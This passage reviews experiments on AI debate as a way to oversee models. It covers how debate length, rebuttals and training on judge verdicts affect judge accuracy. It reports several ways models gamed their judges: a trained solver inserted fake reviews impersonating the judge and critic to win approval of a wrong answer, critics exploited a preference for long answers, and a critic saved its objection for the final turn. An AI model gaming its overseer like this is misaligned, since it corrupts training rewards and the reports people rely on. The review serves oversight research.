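Consultancy changed many judges' verdicts, almost equally from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong verdicts in all three groups and reversed a smaller share of the right ones. One would hope to see this pattern if lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the share of right verdicts that debate reversed ranged from 11% to 26% among groups that had followed the same procedure up to that point, so a single group gives only a rough estimate.

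Across the three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This 11-point gain is smaller than the 16-point gain in the first group, which happened to start unusually low. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the changes may have come from judges reconsidering on their own, as in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

Combined, the three groups give *e* = 16% and *r* = 35%, which would put the plateau at about 69% if further debates kept changing minds at the same rates, though nobody has tested this. The table treats a three-round debate as one step, with no verdicts partway through, so it can't show whether the third round helped. People who are still wrong after one debate may also be harder to persuade than those who changed their minds.

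Deliberation with other people left accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Accuracy rose more with majority voting. Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes after the fact, without any discussion among them, and took each group's majority verdict. That verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it.

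### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also ran the sequence with language models as judges, instructing some to start from a true general belief about the subject and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, average accuracy stayed near 50% throughout, but reading a debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with true beliefs and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with false beliefs. Three rounds of deliberation then more than reversed both changes, bringing accuracy to 84.7% and 15.3%, respectively.

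The reversal came largely from conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who started with a true belief gave up the correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who started with a false belief switched to the correct answer in 17.7%. Here one judge's mistake could make another judge wrong, though this happened during deliberation, after the debate was over. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

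The accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation, while that of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Each judge on the mixed panels also had an invented persona, so the improvement might have come from the personas rather than from mixing the models.

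## Experiments with model judges reading longer debates

Model judges are cheap, so researchers can test the same questions at several debate lengths, which they have rarely done with human judges. In the experiments below, the researchers did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts.

### More pixels and more evidence

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits compared debates of four and six moves, with one pixel revealed per move. In the main version, the lying debater had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

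| Moves | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar committed | Debate, liar uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When debates went from four pixels to six, accuracy rose by 3.7 points with a committed liar and by 14.7 points with an uncommitted one. But it also rose by 11 points without any debate, because six pixels show more of the digit than four, so the extra pixels could account for most or all of the gains. Each debate length also had its own separately trained judge.

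Moving last mattered about as much as the length of the debate. In six-move games against an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

This experiment provides little evidence about how mistakes accumulate. The debaters could not show false pixels, so no move could rest on an earlier false claim. They also played close to perfectly, because they ran 10,000 simulated continuations against the judge before each move.

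### One to six rounds about a hidden story

Debates in words became possible only once language models improved. As late as 2023, Anthropic gave each side a single opening speech because earlier models had not been coherent enough to debate for several rounds.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested a wider range of lengths, from one to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters on 400 questions about stories that the judge could not see. It wrote 16 candidates for each speech, and a second copy of the model, which had not read the story either, picked the most persuasive.

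Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4-Turbo still had room to improve, since in the three-round main experiment the best model judge was right about 76% of the time in debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

Judges in consultancy became more accurate as rounds were added. Khan and colleagues suspect that judges become less deferential as they keep asking questions. Consultants became less persuasive whether they argued for right or wrong answers, and accuracy rises if persuasiveness falls more for the wrong answers. Suppose that consultants with the right answer persuade the judge 90% of the time at first and 85% later, while those with the wrong answer go from 80% to 60%. Accuracy then rises from 55% to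 62.5%, even though the judge may have only become more suspicious and learned nothing new about the story.

### Does the wrong side become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues infer from the debate results that model judges find the debater arguing for the wrong answer more persuasive as the rounds go on. They link this to the correct side's poor choice of quotations, and believe that better quotations would reduce the decline in accuracy.

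When two debaters argue for opposite answers, the judge's accuracy is the same as the correct side's win rate. So explaining GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop in accuracy by saying that the wrong side became more persuasive to it only restates the drop. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady, so by this measure the wrong side didn't become more persuasive to it.

Another of their appendices has evidence for the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo chose among the 16 candidate speeches, it gave each a probability as a measure of how convincing the speech was. Over successive rounds, these probabilities rose for the correct side and fell for the wrong side.

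The results conflict much less when we consider the two judges separately. The probabilities came from GPT-4-Turbo, while the clear loss of accuracy occurred with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same model wrote the debates for both judges, so if poor quotations were enough to cause the decline, GPT-4-Turbo should probably have become less accurate too. Khan and colleagues also describe weaker judges as unable to deliberate effectively as the rounds continue, which would lower accuracy even if no debater's mistake affected a later speech.

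One possible reason GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities moved towards the truth while its accuracy stayed level is that the extra rounds made it surer of verdicts that were already right without correcting the wrong ones. Accuracy depends only on which side the judge considers more likely. Suppose the judge gives the wrong side a probability of 0.25 in seven debates and 0.75 in three others. If more rounds reduce the 0.25 to 0.10 and leave the 0.75 unchanged, the average probability given to the wrong side falls from 0.40 to about 0.30, but the judge is still right in seven debates out of ten.

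The scoring also differed from the judging. Kenton and colleagues note that Khan's team scored each candidate against a dummy argument, whereas the judge read the opponent's actual argument. Only the highest-scoring candidate entered the debate. The wrong side's 16 candidates varied much more in quality than the correct side's, so the wrong side's best speech could have stayed persuasive even as its typical speech got worse.

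So the two appendices can be reconciled, but not in a way that supports the original explanation for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo does lose accuracy, and a weak model's difficulty reading a longer transcript explains the loss at least as well as compounding mistakes do.

### Three rounds against one

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also varied the number of rounds, using nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy in either debate or consultancy.

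Kenton and colleagues suspect that the opening speeches in Khan's debates, where the judge could not see the story, already gave the judge what it needed, leaving little to gain from pointing out an opponent's flaws. Khan's team had found that judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which fits that suspicion. But in five of Kenton's question sets nothing was hidden from the judge, so an extra round could only add argument, and it still made no clear difference.

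But the test could easily have missed a small effect. The five sets had 128 questions each, 640 in total. If accuracy is near 75%, comparing two independent samples of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. Using the same questions at both lengths makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a change of a point or two per round.

Speaking order also made little difference to judges' accuracy. In one version both debaters wrote at the same time, and in another Bob saw Alice's speech before writing his own, so she could never answer his last speech. The second player's large advantage in the pixel game therefore didn't carry over to these debates.

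Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, all on questions where no information was hidden from the judge. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that point. The other twelve questions came from a test built around common falsehoods. Six were ambiguous, and only two of the wrong verdicts came from poor debating by the honest side.

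In total, the honest debater argued poorly in three of the 24 cases, whereas Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of their human judges' mistakes in debate to badly chosen evidence. The samples are small and the judges differ, but the contrast makes sense. A judge who can't see the story can't make up for a missing quotation, but when the judge can see everything, the correction may already be in the transcript, and another round mostly lets the debater repeat it.

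Kenton and colleagues call the lack of improvement with more rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, but say trained debaters might make better use of later rounds.

### Adding rebuttals to a critique

Elasky and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with much stronger models. They used proposer-critic debate, in which the critic was free to agree with the solution. In the short version, the judge gave its verdict right after the critic's opening statement. In the full version, the proposer and critic first exchanged two rounds of speeches. The judge could see the whole task in both versions.

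The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or an exact answer determined whether each solution was right. The table compares full debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points, approximate) |
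|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 1 |

Only the first three gains in macro-F1 are statistically significant. The first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, because the judge did better in consultancy, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

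These gains came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change macro-F1, and for the three pairings that gained from debate, the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues also report how many verdicts changed and how much the error rate moved, from which we can calculate how many verdicts the rebuttals repaired and how many they spoiled. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, for example, 132 verdicts changed and the number of errors fell by two, so 67 wrong verdicts became right and 65 right ones became wrong. In the table, *e* is again the share of right verdicts spoiled and *r* the share of wrong verdicts repaired, with the whole exchange of rebuttals counted as one step.

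| Judge | Debates | Same verdict | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | *e* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 119 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 | 3% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 93.6% | 37 | 26 | 3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6% | 67 | 65 | 8% | 30% |

In the last row, accuracy stayed flat because errors and corrections cancelled out. In the repair model, *e* = 8.5% and *r* = 30% give a plateau of 78%, and this judge's accuracy was already 77.4% before the rebuttals. Some of the changes may be random, however, because a model can give different verdicts on the same transcript.

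Random variation wouldn't explain why 104 of the 132 changes went from rejecting the solution to endorsing it. After the rebuttals, this judge wrongly rejected fewer correct solutions (7.5% of all verdicts, down from 11.4%) but wrongly endorsed more incorrect ones (14.9%, up from 11.1%). That shift is undesirable if the verdicts are to serve as rewards, because endorsing an incorrect solution trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

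The high agreement in the other rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the critic endorsed the solution in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the pairing, and so had nothing to dispute. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, the two sides disagreed in about 25 of the 119 debates. If all seven changed verdicts came from those 25, the rebuttals changed 28% of the contested verdicts. The same calculation gives at most 16% for Qwen3.5-35B and 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rebuttals therefore made almost no difference to Gemini's verdicts, but the sample for Opus is too small to tell.

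On those three pairings, the full version, with rebuttals, cost two to four times as much per task as the short one, which was a lot for what the rebuttals achieved.

### Corrections that nobody used

Several of the published transcripts contain a correction that had no effect. In one, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the right answer was 1. The critic raised this case in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and endorsed the solution with 99% confidence.

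Critics ignored corrections too. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and rejected a correct solution. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its objection. In a programming debate, a critic tracing the code by hand left out a step. The proposer pointed this out, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

These examples show how a debate can get longer without adding a chance to correct mistakes. The critic's original mistake carries over into the next round but doesn't cause a new mistake. Elasky and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate particular failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

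Longer transcripts sometimes led the judge to make mistakes of its own. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen3.5-35B accepted a solution in the short version but rejected it after the rebuttals, even though the proposer and critic both said it was correct. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often with arithmetic errors. Its instructions were to check the code independently and to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which may have encouraged this.

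They then removed those instructions and had the judge read the same debates again. They also tried a larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 without rebuttals | Macro-F1 with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.846 | 0.839 |

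The rebuttals never helped, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The 1.3-point loss in the first row disappears in the second. If the loss is real, this suggests it came from how the judge was told to read the debate rather than from errors building up between the debaters.

### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objections for itself rather than just summarize them.

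Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained from debate and failed for the other two. The critic's advantage over the judge was slightly negative with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points with the smaller Qwen models. A separate model reviewed how the judges had reached their correct verdicts. The judges that gained from debate did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the full debates reviewed. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, perhaps because it left the checking to the critic.

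The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of the pairings gained nothing, so being better at checking isn't enough to produce a gain.

This account would also explain why rebuttals add so little. On the pairings that gained, judges who had seen the critic's opening scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. They had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, and the critic could not change its stance once the speeches began, so further speeches could help only if the judge learned to recognize when the critic was wrong.

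Results with a different judge support the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge was much better without a critic but hardly any better with one.

Still, this pattern comes from five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, and the critic and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same mistakes.

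In consultancy, by contrast, the later speeches did matter on the puzzles. Adding the proposer's defence reduced the judges' errors by 5 to 7 points. With Opus 4.5, wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, while wrongful endorsements rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Khan and colleagues thought their judge improved in longer consultancies because it became less trusting. Here the judge improved as it became more trusting, because it had started out rejecting too many correct solutions.

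### The same number of turns, used differently

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the maximum length at five turns, each with a speech from both sides, and changed what the speakers did. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right.

In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for all five turns. In the proposed alternative, disagreement resolution, the models identified where they conflicted, could adopt each other's answers, and stopped once they agreed. In double consultancy, each model wrote five arguments without seeing the other's. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

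Average accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, but a judge wouldn't know in advance which model was stronger.

The gap between debate and double consultancy is the result most relevant to debate length. Both protocols gave the judge five turns from each side, but accuracy was almost 8 points lower in debate, where the speakers answered each other. The number of turns therefore can't fully explain how these judges performed. Because every debate ran to five turns, we can't tell whether judges would have been more accurate after one. The result may also be specific to weak judges. In a further test that included GPT-4, disagreement resolution did better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points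 worse with the stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues report that at least 96% of the collaborative discussions ended in agreement. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking often agreed on the right answer after one turn, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 took longer to agree and settled on a wrong answer more often.

The counts of how often each model switched answers also give *e* and *r* for a single turn. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer 86% of the time and a wrong one 87% of the time, while Kimi abandoned a right answer 27% of the time and a wrong one 48% of the time. When a debater switches as readily as GPT-4o, a single mistaken argument can turn a disagreement into a shared error. The judge then offers little protection, since GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

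## Experiments where models are selected or trained on the judge's verdicts

When a judge only evaluates finished debates, each mistake affects just one verdict, but a model trained with the judge's verdicts as rewards can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge rarely made at first. An extra turn of debate can therefore matter in training even if it hardly changes verdicts on a fixed set of solutions.

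Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are bluffs, which are wrong but sound very confident. The judge scores correct solutions 0.9, ordinary wrong ones 0.1, and bluffs 1.0 because they sound so confident. If it approves everything above 0.5, its accuracy is 98%. A critic that exposed every bluff, lowering the bluffs' scores to 0.1, would raise accuracy by only 2 points, and most experiments on fixed transcripts were too small to detect a gain of that size.

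Now suppose the model writes several solutions and submits the one with the highest score.

| Solutions written | Submitted solution correct, judge alone | Submitted solution correct, with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% |
| 50 | 36% | over 99% |

With the judge alone, accuracy first rises as the number of solutions grows, because selection removes ordinary mistakes. It then falls as it becomes likely that at least one of the solutions is a bluff. The judge's scores keep rising even as accuracy falls, which is a sign of judge hacking. Training can make this worse because the model starts to write more bluffs.

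In these experiments, the judge's mistake builds up during selection or training, rather than over the turns of a debate as in the no-repair model. Even a debate of two or three turns might therefore stop it from building up.

### Two rounds of training in 2024

Anthropic's debate training in 2023, with one speech per side, did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to achieve a significant gain from debate training, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. The debates had two rounds ("turns" in the paper). Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, then each replied to the other. For the judge, they trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts.

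Each time the model being trained had to speak, the researchers sampled two speeches, so each debate branched into four transcripts. They scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in its side across the transcripts that contained it, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring speech in each pair. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. Training a lone consultant in the same way did not clearly improve accuracy.

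The second round of debate doesn't seem to have made the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-round debates, in which neither side can answer the other, and the judge was just as accurate as with two rounds. In the two-round setting, its accuracy was 77% with debate and 75% when it read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's.

The one-round models also showed that having an opponent in training can matter even when neither side replies to the other. A one-round debate looks to the judge just like two consultants giving one speech each, but from halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with the models trained on debate. A likely reason is that an empty speech hurts a debater more than a consultant, because the judge can compare it with an opponent's better speech. In the two-round setting, the fully trained debater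 quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before debate training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first.

The consultants also seemed to have learned the quirks of one judge. When GPT-4o replaced the judge used in training, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, while the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51.

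These debaters had to defend assigned answers, so training could make their arguments more useful but not their answers more accurate. Later studies let a proposer write its own solution and measured how often that solution was right.

### Selecting solutions from a tree of debates

Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from a large pool of debates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, along with their critiques and rebuttals. These form a finite game tree in which each path is a complete debate. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" relative to "no".

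The researchers compared three protocols, in which the judge read the solution alone, the solution with a critique, or the solution with a critique and a rebuttal. In the full version, selection starts at the end of the debate and works backwards:

1. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals that raise its score most.
2. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that leave the lowest score once the proposer has replied.
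3. The proposer favours the solutions with the highest remaining scores.

The strength of selection can vary at each step. If a pool of *N* solutions is ranked from worst to best, the probability that the best of *n* random draws is the solution in position *k* is (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. Applying the formula requires no new samples, so researchers can use a single tree to see what happens when the proposer, the critic or both select more strongly.

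In an invented example, the judge scores solution X at 0.9 and solution Y at 0.7 when it reads them alone, so the proposer submits X, which is wrong. The critic has two possible critiques of each solution. X scores 0.8 after a vague critique and 0.2 after one that finds the flaw, while Y scores 0.65 after one critique and 0.60 after the other. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, X scores 0.2 and Y scores 0.6, so the proposer submits Y. The proposer also submits Y if the critic picks at random, because X then averages 0.5 and Y averages 0.625. A critic can therefore correct the proposer's choice even when its own critiques are not selected.

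### What the critique and the rebuttal added

The main experiment used 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

On the programming problems, selecting on the judge's verdict alone led to judge hacking, meaning the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the ARC puzzles, selection with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal also helped. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

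A rebuttal always defends the solution, whether or not the solution is correct, so it can persuade the judge to dismiss a good critique as well as a bad one. On Lean, the rebuttals apparently led the judge to accept too many wrong proofs, possibly because a judge answering in a single word can't easily tell whether a proof will pass the computer's check and has to rely on what the two sides claim.

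These benefits from rebuttals contrast with the null result from Elasky and colleagues, and the critics' instructions may explain part of the difference. Elasky's critics usually endorsed the solution, whereas the critic in Arcadia Alignment's study was told never to concede, so it attacked even correct solutions. Some of the gain from rebuttals may therefore come from undoing damage from the critiques.

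Optimizing the critic by favouring the most damaging of ten critiques had no clear effect on accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, picking the most damaging critique had almost no effect except on programming problems with rebuttals, while averaging the judge's scores over several critiques had a large effect. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality.

The effect varied by question. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they could work out an input on which the program failed. One of these programs used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a star with *N* arms of length *M*. The judge scored the solution at 0.59 after a critique that contained no counterexample. When a stronger critic tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the right number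 was 4, the score fell to zero.

But the right number is 5, because the first move reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The critique used a wrong number to refute a wrong formula. A debate can contain a mistake and still lead to the right verdict, so counting errors in transcripts would overstate the harm those errors do.

### Debate or just more thinking?

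A full debate contains much more text than a single solution, so the gains might have come from the extra computation. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate transcript. The extra thinking made solutions more accurate in all three domains. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and ARC, but worse on Lean. Even with the extra thinking, selection against the judge alone led to judge hacking in two of the three domains.

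The extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains on programming and ARC. However, the control gave more text to the proposer rather than to the judge, so it doesn't show how the judge would respond to an equally long transcript without disagreement.

Letting the judge think before answering raised accuracy on the programming problems when there was no critic, but otherwise made little difference. The critic is a stronger model than the judge, so its arguments probably helped the judge more than the judge's own reasoning could.

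The results are uncertain because there were so few questions, and strong selection adds noise because the outcome then depends on a handful of solutions. The researchers repeated the comparison on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right. The overall pattern held, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on ARC.

To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to be suspicious. Early mistakes could therefore weaken a later correct argument, as error compounding would require, but the researchers did not measure how often this changed a verdict.

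The exponential growth in compute also keeps this method from going much deeper. Reinforcement learning needs only a sample of complete debates at each step, and Guan and Hou used it in *When Debate Fails* to train models on recursive debates.

### Training with a critique

Unlike selection, which can only choose among solutions a model already writes, training can teach it to write new kinds. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in which they trained models on debates of up to three turns. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. It voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

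The protocols are named for the order of speakers. In A, the judge read only Alice's solution. In AB, Bob added a critique, and in ABA, Alice then wrote a rebuttal. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues would keep only Alice's first speech after training, and use the later turns to make her reward more accurate. They therefore accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's solutions improve. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty.

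| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only (A) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

AB's peak was about 2 points higher than A's, which is 45% of the gap between A and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

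The difference after the peak matters more, because on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they couldn't simply stop training there. Under A, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Under AB, both held up for much longer.

In A, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of solutions. In one problem, a secretary types nine letters from the top of a pile that grows during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice answered 128, since each of the first seven letters may or may not remain. She missed that letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or might arrive at various points after it, which makes the right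 answer 704. Her solution included an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge praised her logic, and the real judge approved the solution. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Debate training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training would delay judge hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless, so it could account for some of AB's stability, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

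### When a rebuttal helps

In preliminary experiments with the same judge, ABA did no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge already performed well enough with only a critique. In one AB debate from late in training, Alice correctly solved an equation involving logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting her own conditions. The judge rechecked the algebra and dismissed the objection, so Alice did not need a rebuttal.

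The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, ABA did best, followed by AB and then A, both in how well the verdicts continued to match the truth and in the accuracy of Alice's solutions. Alice reached nearly the same accuracy when trained with the weakened judge and the rebuttal as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

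The transcripts suggest why. Under AB, Bob easily swayed the weakened judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Under ABA, the judge went back to considering the mathematics, although Alice's rebuttals relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. In terms of the repair model, the judge needs Alice to do the repair only when it can't check a false objection itself.

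The evidence for this order is limited, however. Kenton and colleagues do not report the number of runs for the weakened judge, so each protocol may have had only one. Protocols with more turns also train Alice's solutions more slowly, which could delay judge hacking by itself. Each step trains one randomly chosen turn, so on average her solution gets all of the training in A, half in AB and a third in ABA. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the protocols after equal amounts of training on solutions.

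### Why longer critiques made training fail

The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced with instructions and penalties, all prevented this and led to similar accuracy.

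Longer critiques and an added rebuttal both lengthen the transcript, but they had very different effects. Longer critiques gave more power to Bob, who already had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote. A rebuttal let Alice answer him. The total length of a debate is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on training. The limits also have a drawback, because a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

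Bob's standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often agreed with Alice. By the end he rarely did, because only a vote against Alice earned him a reward. Elasky's null result for rebuttals came from untrained critics, so it may not hold for trained ones.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could do better when his reward depended on the truth. He learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can recognize a mistake therefore won't necessarily get the judge to act on it. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

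The two studies differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was enough, while in preliminary experiments at DeepMind, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. This may be because selection chooses among the solutions of an unchanged model, which an unchanged critic may handle well, while a proposer in training can develop tricks that the critic has never faced. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggested that a stronger critic might start to help once the proposer had learned to exploit a fixed one.

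### A final word for the critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge even as solutions improved. Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They compared a two-turn debate (a solution and a critique) with a four-turn version that added a rebuttal and a final critique.

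The proposer's solutions became more accurate in both versions, more so than with training on the judge's verdicts on unopposed solutions but less so than with training on correct answers. But in the four-turn run, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then call it wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

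Solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts become less accurate, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy is only 54.5%, but a correct solution is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. Judge accuracy can therefore fall as debates get longer without the model in training getting worse.

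These results come from a single random seed. With a stronger judge, the protocols' results were too close to tell apart. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had already mastered most of the problems, and suggest that this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 600 words).

The longer debates in the two training studies end with different speakers, the proposer in ABA and the critic in the four-turn debate. Neither study changed the last speaker while keeping the number of turns the same, so the benefit of the rebuttal in ABA may come from the proposer speaking last rather than from the greater depth.

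## Experiments with critiques of critiques

In the training studies, critics rewarded for winning learned to mislead the judge. Wen and colleagues tested critiques of critiques with no reward for winning. Each critic also answered the original question, and the accuracy of each level of critique was the share of its answers that were correct.

Their guidelines for participants include an example about a Chinese text on traditional crafts. The question asks which of four items does not reflect the value of handing such crafts down. One answer picks farm tools, and the other picks medical pottery because the text mentions only kitchen pottery. Two level-one critics side with the second answer, and one adds that the text says farm tools bear the marks of handicraft. The level-two critic agrees with their choice but objects that "handicraft marks" need not mean traditional craftsmanship.

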